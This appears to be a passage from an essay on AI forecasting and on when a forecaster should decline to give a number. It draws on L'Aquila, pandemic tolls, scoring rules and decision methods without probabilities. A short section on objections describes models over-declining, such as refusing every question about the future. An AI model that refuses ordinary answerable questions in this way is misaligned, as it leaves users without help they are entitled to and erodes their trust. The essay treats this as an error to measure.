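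Using AI to find where forecasting skill ends is more promising. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub could withdraw its bad forecasts because it had scored every target and horizon separately, and AI makes it affordable to do this for many subjects. Testing 500 questions in each of five subjects at four horizons would take 10,000 forecasts. These would cost $80,000 at $8 each, while a human team would cost $200 million at $20,000 per question. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the human crowd's forecast and measuring how much they improve on it, so that they can't score well by copying people.

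Reliably measuring how a system's accuracy changes with the forecast horizon requires live questions, because information about past events leaks into tests. Results for even a five-year horizon will therefore take years, but results for shorter horizons could still be useful. If a system's advantage over the base rate had disappeared by 12 months, an institution would have a strong reason not to ask it about 2040. An advantage as large at 12 months as at one month would be mildly encouraging, though 14 years is a long way to extrapolate.

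On the fourth premise, the reasons FutureSearch's system gave were probably more useful than its number. A virologist can dispute the claim about vaccines, and a statistician can look for better data on colds. In IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters*, the superforecaster Michael Story recalls Dominic Cummings, the British Prime Minister's chief adviser early in the pandemic, similarly saying that some of the most useful material he received was qualitative information, not forecasts. But a good explanation can also make people trust a poor forecast.

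### How people respond to a model's confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model's internal confidence in its answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions with users' confidence in those answers. Users tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, users judged its accuracy more accurately and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

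Hedging can also change what people do. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

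Help from a model can raise people's confidence whether or not they are right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged factual claims and rated their confidence. Without help, their confidence was low. With search results or a model's explanation, their average confidence, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.6 for both correct and incorrect judgements.

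AI assistants have improved people's forecasts on short-range questions. In a study of 991 people, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave one group an assistant that followed the methods of superforecasters and another group an assistant designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates. Both groups were roughly a quarter more accurate than a control group, which used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Even the bad assistant helped, which is encouraging, but it also means that people accepted help from a system with serious faults, on questions where its information happened to be better than theirs.

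Combining human and machine forecasts works best when people and machines make different mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) suggests having the model predict whether human forecasts will be too high or too low, and then adjust its own in the opposite direction. This requires some idea of how people err on the question, which is hard to get for events that have never happened.

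All of these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers knew or would soon learn. Steyvers and colleagues could match the model's wording to its confidence because they could check that confidence against the answers. No such check is possible for a forecast about colds in 2040. If a system is wrongly sure of its 7%, wording that reflects its confidence will make users wrongly sure too. The idea that 212 sources would affect people in the same way as a long explanation is plausible, but it is also only a guess.

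### What governments have done

There is little public evidence that governments use general-purpose AI forecasters to make decisions, although intelligence agencies would be unlikely to announce that they do. The best-documented government uses of AI forecasts are in weather forecasting, where forecasters can check their results daily. In June 2026 the British Foreign Office and the Met Office, the national weather service, announced a joint project to use AI-enabled forecasts to help other countries prepare for extreme weather (Hunt, 2026, *UK government to use AI to improve global preparation for climate shocks*).

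The British government has published five scenarios for the future of AI, for which there is no such record. Aldane (2026), in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, reports that the Government Office for Science wanted to give officials a structured way to explore plausible futures. Officials can check whether a policy would work in all five scenarios without knowing which is most likely.

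Officials can act quickly on an AI error, as one American case shows, although it did not involve a forecast. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, write that the military had begun making plans in response. The report was false, and analysts had used AI to produce it. The military could discover the error because the report described what the ship was carrying at the time, but it could not check a forecast about a war in 2040 in the same way.

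Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, spoke at the same conference as Tetlock. She wants predictive tools to take her "up to the point of decision", with a human responsible for what follows. That would make it harder for officials to avoid blame by citing an AI forecast, but only if their superiors reject that excuse.

People who hand forecasting to a machine also lose some benefits of doing it themselves, which accuracy scores don't measure. Harford compares it to having a language model write an essay, because however good the result, the person who typed the prompt hasn't thought it through. A scenario exercise is valuable partly because experts and decision-makers have to talk to one another. Harford also cites a finding by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

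Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes an internal British government website, in use for some years, where civil servants, intelligence professionals and diplomats forecast geopolitical events anonymously and debate their answers. If an AI forecaster answered the questions for them, they might get more accurate forecasts but learn less. Making their own forecasts first and then comparing them with the AI's would reduce that loss and stop them from anchoring on its answer.

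Some officials never think carefully about the obstacles to a policy. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls watching four men in Downing Street make policy overnight, with pizza and beer, for announcement the next morning. If officials like these spent five minutes with an AI forecaster, it would not replace any careful thought, and its list of obstacles might lead them to think more carefully.

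Gilbert's main example suggests that more warnings are not always enough. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice launched a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales, which was forecast to bring £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The ministry paid private companies partly by results, but reoffending figures took two years to arrive and could not show which company was responsible. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. She thinks the ministry failed to ask the people who would have to carry out the reform. An AI forecaster could have pointed out the delay in the data within minutes, but the ministry went ahead without a pilot, despite objections from its own probation staff.

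## How to decline a forecast

A forecaster who can't supply the number an institution wants can respond in several ways, some of them worse than guessing. Suppose a town has felt small tremors for weeks, and its mayor asks a seismologist whether a large earthquake will strike within days.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusing to help | "I can't comment on that." |
| Hedging | "A large earthquake is possible." |
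| Reassuring | "There is no danger." |
| Declining | "Nobody can tell you whether one will strike this week. The chance is small but far above normal, so people in weak buildings may want to sleep elsewhere." |

Declining a forecast means withholding only the part of the answer that nobody can support. The refusal gives the mayor nothing to act on, and the hedge gives her little more. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people used and understood the word "possible" for chances anywhere from 17% to 89%. The reassurance is still a forecast, even without a number, because it puts the chance at or near zero.

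### L'Aquila

In October 2008 a swarm of small earthquakes began around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. A local laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, started predicting earthquakes from radon gas, and at least two of his predictions were false alarms. On the morning of 30 March 2009 the regional civil protection agency announced that it expected no more shocks. A magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck that afternoon.

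Guido Bertolaso, who headed the national Department of Civil Protection, rang a regional official to complain about the announcement, because nobody should promise that there will be no earthquakes. In the same call, which police were recording, he then dictated another forecast of no earthquake. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) quotes the call from the trial documents. Bertolaso said he was sending the country's best seismologists to L'Aquila as a "media move", to "reassure and calm people". They would say that 100 tremors were better than silence, because tremors release energy and so "the big one" would never come.

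The experts met the next evening for an hour. According to the minutes, the geophysicist Enzo Boschi said that an earthquake like the one that destroyed the city in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out. Another member, Franco Barberi, said that the swarm predicted nothing and that the only defence was to strengthen buildings. Before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had told a television crew that there was "no danger" and that the continuous release of energy was favourable. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) recounts that he agreed when a journalist suggested a glass of wine. Two of the scientists later told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with the claim about energy.

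At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. The surgeon Vincenzo Vittorini had grown up in a family that slept outdoors after every tremor. He told Hall that the official assurances had helped persuade him to keep his wife and daughter inside that night. Both died when their building collapsed.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutor accused them of assessing the risk of an earthquake poorly and giving the public incomplete and contradictory information. Many scientists abroad thought that Italy was punishing its seismologists for failing to predict the earthquake, but the prosecutor denied this and accepted that nobody could have predicted it.

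An appeal court cleared the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the court acquitted him over 16 of the deaths but not over 13 others. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later. It ruled that the scientists' only task had been to give technical advice, and that the department was responsible for what it told the public.

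Researchers still disagree about where the reassurance came from. Imperiale and Vanclay call the meeting a political stunt and suspect some of the scientists of complicity or naivety. Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues argue in *The l'Aquila trial* that the message did not originate at the meeting. De Bernardinis gave his interview before the meeting, which supports their view. But the committee didn't issue its usual formal statement afterwards, which could have corrected him.

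The officials could have given a forecast that the evidence supported. An earlier study of swarms in three other parts of Italy had found that a major earthquake followed a medium-sized shock within several days about 2% of the time. *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan 2013) estimates that the swarm had raised the danger by as much as 100 times, although a large earthquake remained unlikely. Jordan, who chaired an international commission that reviewed the disaster for the Italian government, thinks Giuliani's predictions drew officials into answering a yes-or-no question, "Will we be hit by a larger earthquake?"

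The experts were right that the swarm could not tell anyone an earthquake was coming. But it could still have changed the risk, and someone told that "the swarm predicts nothing" could easily infer that it hadn't. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009), by the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection, distinguishes a prediction, which states that an earthquake will or won't happen, from a forecast, which gives its probability. Officials in L'Aquila should have declined to make a prediction and given a forecast.

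A forecast of a 2% chance would have been useful to only some people. A city that evacuated on every such warning would do so needlessly 49 times out of 50. But a family in a cracked building might well have found it worth spending a few nights in the car.

### Degrees of answer

A forecaster can give several answers between a full forecast and silence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has a scale for choosing among them. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) describes six levels, from quantities that scientists barely understand to those with a full probability distribution. Under this guidance, authors should give the most informative answer that the evidence supports and explain its basis. At the lowest level they give no estimate, but they still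 say what the quantity depends on and which indicators to watch. They should not use "about as likely as not", defined as a chance of 33% to 66%, to mean that they don't know.

The table applies a simplified version of the scale to the question "How many people will the next pandemic kill?"

| Degree of answer | Possible reply | Is it warranted? |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | A probability for every possible toll | No, because the record says too little about the worst cases |
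| Range | A two-in-three chance of 300,000 to 50 million deaths | Yes, if the next pandemic resembles the last five |
| Order of magnitude | "Millions" | No, because past tolls differ by a factor of more than 100 |
| Direction only | An earlier vaccine would lower the toll | Yes |
| No estimate | No figure for an engineered virus, only the factors that matter | Yes, because there are no past cases |

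The range comes from a simple argument about ranks. Influenza killed about 50 million people from 1918, about a million in each of the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, and roughly 300,000 in 2009. COVID-19 had killed about 15 million by the end of 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate. If the next pandemic comes from the same process, its toll is equally likely to take any of six places in the ranking: below all five, above all five, or in one of the four gaps between them. The chance that it falls between the lowest and the highest is therefore 4/6. With *n* past cases the chance is

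(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

This holds whether or not the distribution is fat-tailed. It also gives a one-in-six chance of a toll above 50 million, but does not indicate how far above.

The assumption that the next pandemic will be like the last five is shaky. The 1918 toll, scaled to today's population, would exceed 200 million. Medicine has improved since then, but laboratories can now alter viruses. The choice of cases matters less than one might expect. Adding HIV/AIDS, which has killed about 40 million people over several decades, leaves both ends of the range unchanged and raises the chance from 67% to 71%.

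An order-of-magnitude estimate can be more precise than a range, even though it sounds vaguer. An earlier IPCC note defined it as knowing a quantity to within a factor of 10, and the range here is far wider than that. A forecaster therefore has to check each answer on the scale against the evidence, rather than move down the scale until an answer feels modest enough.

An AI forecaster could reply like this:

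> Nobody can give a reliable single figure for the next pandemic's death toll. The worst pandemics kill so many more people than the others that we can't estimate the average toll from a few past cases. The five main pandemics since 1918, leaving out HIV/AIDS, killed between about 300,000 and 50 million people each. If the next one is like them, there is about a two-in-three chance that its toll will fall in that range and a one-in-six chance that it will be higher. The one-in-six figure may be too low, because the population is more than four times as large as in 1918, or too high, because vaccines now arrive sooner. It does not cover engineered viruses, because there are no past cases to learn from. If you are planning hospital capacity, you could test your plan against several tolls, including one well above 50 million. The signs to watch for are a new virus that spreads easily between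 people and early estimates of the share of infected people who die. You could ask again when researchers have measured both. It may then be possible to forecast deaths a few weeks ahead, though probably not the final toll.

This takes under a minute to read. An official in a hurry might quote only "300,000 to 50 million", but a range that wide is unlikely to give anyone false confidence.

### Scoring a forecaster who may abstain

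Developers will train AI forecasters to reply this way only if they can score the replies. The simplest method is to charge a fixed penalty for abstaining. Suppose a tournament uses the Brier score, where lower is better, and charges 0.2 for no answer. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p*, and says so, expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*). She should therefore answer only if

*p*(1 − *p*) < 0.2

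which means when *p* is below about 28% or above about 72%. Between those values she does better to abstain.

| Question | Honest probability | Expected score | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50%, from known odds | 0.25 | Abstaining |
| Obscure lawsuit | 50%, from no information | 0.25 | Abstaining |
| Rain tomorrow | 10%, from a tested model | 0.09 | Answering |
| Unprecedented disaster | 1%, from a guess | 0.01 | Answering |

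Like a confidence threshold, this rule silences a well-founded 50% and rewards an unfounded 1%.

Organisers could instead supply a base rate *b* for each question and enter it for anyone who abstains. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* expects the base rate to score (*q* − *b*)² worse than her own forecast. If answering carries a penalty of 0.01, she should answer only when she disagrees with the base rate by more than 10 percentage points. For the coin, she can abstain and the organisers enter 50%, with no loss of accuracy. But an overconfident forecaster will still answer too often, and for an unprecedented disaster the organisers have no base rate to enter.

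Another approach is to let forecasters give a range of probabilities and score the range. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that an honest range can't always score better than every alternative if the score is a single number that changes smoothly with the forecast.

An example shows why. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 50% costs 0.25 whatever happens. Consider what a range of 40% to 60% could cost:

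- If it also costs 0.25, a forecaster has no reason to give the range instead of 50%.
- If it costs more, she should say 50% even when the range is what she believes.
- If it costs less, someone who really believes 50% should pretend to be unsure.

Making the penalty depend on whether the event happens doesn't help, because the same argument then works with a number other than 50%. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler extend the theorem slightly and discuss which of the requirements to give up.

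In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) get around this problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. A minister might act on the middle of a range or on its worst case. If the forecaster knew that only the worst case would count, she could be careless about the other end. The minister therefore announces only the probability of using each method, then draws one at random, and the score depends on the draw. Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable rule of this kind makes the honest range the best report. But the rule rewards a forecaster for stating what she believes, and she may honestly believe a range for which she has no evidence.

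Differences between versions of a language model can also provide a range of probabilities. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) fine-tuned several versions of a model on the same data. The system commits to an answer only if the lowest probability any version gives that answer is higher than the highest probability any version gives another answer. Otherwise, it lists the answers still in contention. On multiple-choice questions, it committed 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. It committed less often when the researchers corrupted the information it was given.

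Those questions had known answers, and the rule would need changing for forecasts. If three versions put the chance of a war at 1%, 10% and 30%, the system would commit to "no war". All three give peace the higher probability, but an official would still need to know about the 30% estimate.

None of these methods tests whether a model can recognise a question that nobody can answer. That test would need an answer key, which researchers could build by sorting thousands of settled questions by subject and horizon and finding the groups in which some forecasting method had beaten the base rate. A model would classify each question in advance by the degree of answer it allows, and would lose marks for forecasting where nobody has skill and for declining where somebody does. Pairs of similar questions would be especially useful. For example, the Forecast Hub kept its forecasts of COVID-19 cases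 one week ahead but withdrew those four weeks ahead.

The key would need regular updating, because better methods make more questions answerable. It would also have gaps at long horizons. No AI forecaster has results for ten-year forecasts, so human reviewers would have to judge whether such questions can be answered, as they could for human experts.

### Deciding without a forecast

An official who is told that nobody knows still has to choose. Suppose a regional health service must decide how many reserve beds to build before the next pandemic. Each bed costs £100,000 to build, and each bed the service is short in the pandemic costs £200,000, including a value for the harm to patients. The table shows the total cost of each option in millions of pounds, with its regret in brackets. Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option for that pandemic.

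| Option | Mild: no extra beds needed | Serious: 1,000 needed | Severe: 3,000 needed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build none | 0 (0) | 200 (100) | 600 (300) | 300 |
| Build 1,000 | 100 (100) | 100 (0) | 500 (200) | 200 |
| Build 3,000 | 300 (300) | 300 (200) | 300 (0) | 300 |

The minimax regret rule, which Savage proposed in 1951, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is 1,000 beds. The rule needs no probabilities, and it is less pessimistic than planning only for the worst case, which would mean building 3,000.

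But ignoring probabilities can be expensive. Building 1,000 beds saves money on average only if the chance of a serious or severe pandemic is above 50%. If the service had good evidence that four pandemics in five would be mild, building none would be £60 million cheaper on average. Here too, the decision implies a probability, which may be implausible.

The choice can also depend on an option that nobody takes. Suppose an insurer offers a policy that would cost the service £350 million in a mild or serious pandemic, but only £150 million, after the payout, in a severe one. The best result in a severe pandemic is now £150 million, so the largest regret from building 1,000 beds rises to £350 million. The largest regret from building 3,000 is still £300 million, so the rule now picks 3,000 beds, even though the service doesn't buy the insurance. Defenders of the rule can answer that new options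 ought to matter because regret is a comparison with what one could have done. They describe regret fairly, but their answer is a poor reason to build 2,000 more beds.

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out in a 2003 book, uses a computer to test a plan against thousands of possible futures. For the hospital beds it would work roughly like this:

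1. Analysts choose a plan, such as 1,000 beds, and decide what would count as failure.
2. They simulate it under many combinations of assumptions about how fast the virus spreads, how ill people become and how many nurses are off sick.
3. They look for what the failures have in common. The plan might fail mostly when admissions double in under a week.
4. They change the plan to deal with those cases and test it again.

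The new plan might be to build 1,000 beds and spend another £30 million preparing a site for 2,000 more, which the service would open if admissions passed a set level. If opening them cost £240 million, the plan would cost £130 million in a mild or serious pandemic and £370 million in a severe one. Its largest regret is £130 million, lower than for any option in the original table. The plan depends on the service noticing the rise in admissions early enough, which is much easier than forecasting the final toll.

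The main criticism of this method is that it can bring probabilities back unnoticed. If a plan succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated futures, that figure depends on which futures the analysts chose to simulate, but readers can easily mistake it for an 80% chance of success. Every simulation also omits whatever the model leaves out, such as voluntary changes in behaviour in the British pandemic models. And when a plan fails only under certain conditions, somebody still has to judge whether those conditions are likely enough to be worth guarding against, though that is a narrower question than how bad the next pandemic will be.

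### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has been moving from probabilities towards scenarios. From 1996 it published its inflation forecasts as fan charts, whose shaded bands covered 90% of the outcomes the Bank thought likely. In November 2021 it expected inflation to peak at about 5% the following April. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices.

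The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In April 2024 he recommended that it drop the fan charts and publish alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast. He thought the charts had weak foundations and gave the public little information. The Bank agreed to act on his recommendations. Its May 2025 report included one scenario in which uncertainty weakened spending and inflation fell faster, and another in which wages and prices kept inflation high for longer.

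Unlike a fan chart, a scenario can explain why inflation might turn out differently and what the Bank would do about it. But anyone could check whether about 90% of outcomes fell inside the fan, and a scenario without a probability can't be checked that way. Readers may also take two scenarios as the limits of what could happen, as some people in Grand Forks did with the two flood levels. The case for giving up probabilities is weaker for inflation than for pandemic deaths, because the Bank has decades of its own forecast errors. It could print the typical size of those errors beside its scenarios.

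### Objections to declining

The most practical objection to declining is that the client will ask someone else. When British modellers gave ministers no probabilities for Omicron, one minister got a forecast from a doctor he knew. Jordan warns that a lack of official information about earthquakes invites amateur predictions like Giuliani's. His commission recommended that governments publish earthquake probabilities regularly, in quiet periods as well as during swarms, and decide in advance what probability should trigger each precaution. People used to seeing a daily chance of 1 in 10,000 will understand what a rise to 1 in 100 means.

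Knowing how to decline a forecast won't help a consultant whose client wants certainty and can hire a rival. The essay on uncertainty in Issues in Science and Technology puts the responsibility on clients, who should protect candid experts and use them "to inform decisions, not to justify them". A client who wants a number to protect itself from blame has little reason to follow this advice. Institutions could make declining easier by requiring every forecast they buy to come with the forecaster's record on similar questions, since the rival would then have to produce one too.

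A second objection is that declining to forecast can withhold useful information. In 2005, specialists with no track record in such forecasts put the chance of H5N1 bird flu spreading efficiently among humans at around 10%. They also expected the virus to kill about 15% of the people it infected, so even a 10% chance was a strong reason to prepare. Baruch Fischhoff notes that the extensive press coverage never mentioned the 10%, so readers could have taken the experts' alarm to mean 70%. He argues that experts who withhold a probability for fear of sounding too precise leave people to guess, and that people misread words more often than numbers.

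He is right when the alternative is a vague warning. His argument is weaker when the alternative is an explicit account of what nobody knows, along with a base rate or a range. It is also weaker on subjects such as human extinction, where experts differ so widely that a single expert's figure depends more on which expert the client asked than on the risk.

The third objection is that models may learn to decline too much. A model could avoid every unwarranted forecast by refusing all questions about the future, including whether it will rain tomorrow. ChatGPT had the opposite fault in a March 2025 test described by Ulmer and colleagues, in which it was asked to identify the sources of news excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time and never declined to answer. Some newer models decline far more often, and users who are told "nobody can know that" in reply to an easy question will stop believing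 it in reply to a hard one. Developers therefore need to measure both errors.

### When the client insists

Suppose the official reads the reply about pandemics and says the form has space for only one number. The forecaster could give the middle of the five past tolls, about 1 million deaths, and label it a guess, or it could decline to give a single number and repeat the range.

Giving the number respects the official's right to decide, and may keep the official from inventing a worse one. But the label can get lost, as the assumptions behind the 49-foot figure did at Grand Forks. A figure of 1 million would be especially misleading, because by the same argument about ranks, the next pandemic has a one-in-three chance of killing more people than COVID-19 had by the end of 2021.

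A number labelled as a guess suits plans that are easy to revise. Withholding the number is better when the official is likely to publish it or when there is no base rate behind it. If the forecaster does give a number, it should round it and put the warning in the same sentence, for example "about 1 million, with a one-in-three chance of more than 15 million". Ulmer and colleagues report that people take round numbers as approximate and others as exact, so "under 10%" expresses a rough guess better than "7%".

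Averaging labelled numbers from more experts doesn't solve the problem. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors of experts' point forecasts were fat-tailed in data from many fields, so adding experts made the average worse. Adding experts helped when they gave probability distributions instead.

AI developers' published guidelines partly cover how to decline a forecast. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, told them to express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does. It ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have, and warns that an unhelpful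 answer is not automatically safe.

Both documents would rule out telling the people of L'Aquila that there was no danger. They are less helpful on the pandemic question. OpenAI's ranking assumes that an answer is right or wrong, but a forecast of a 5% chance is neither, whether or not the event happens. Anthropic's standard concerns the match between a model's words and its confidence, and a model can accurately report its confidence in a figure that no record supports. A rule for forecasts would also need to cover what that confidence is based on, and require the model to tell the user when it is not based on anything that anyone has tested.
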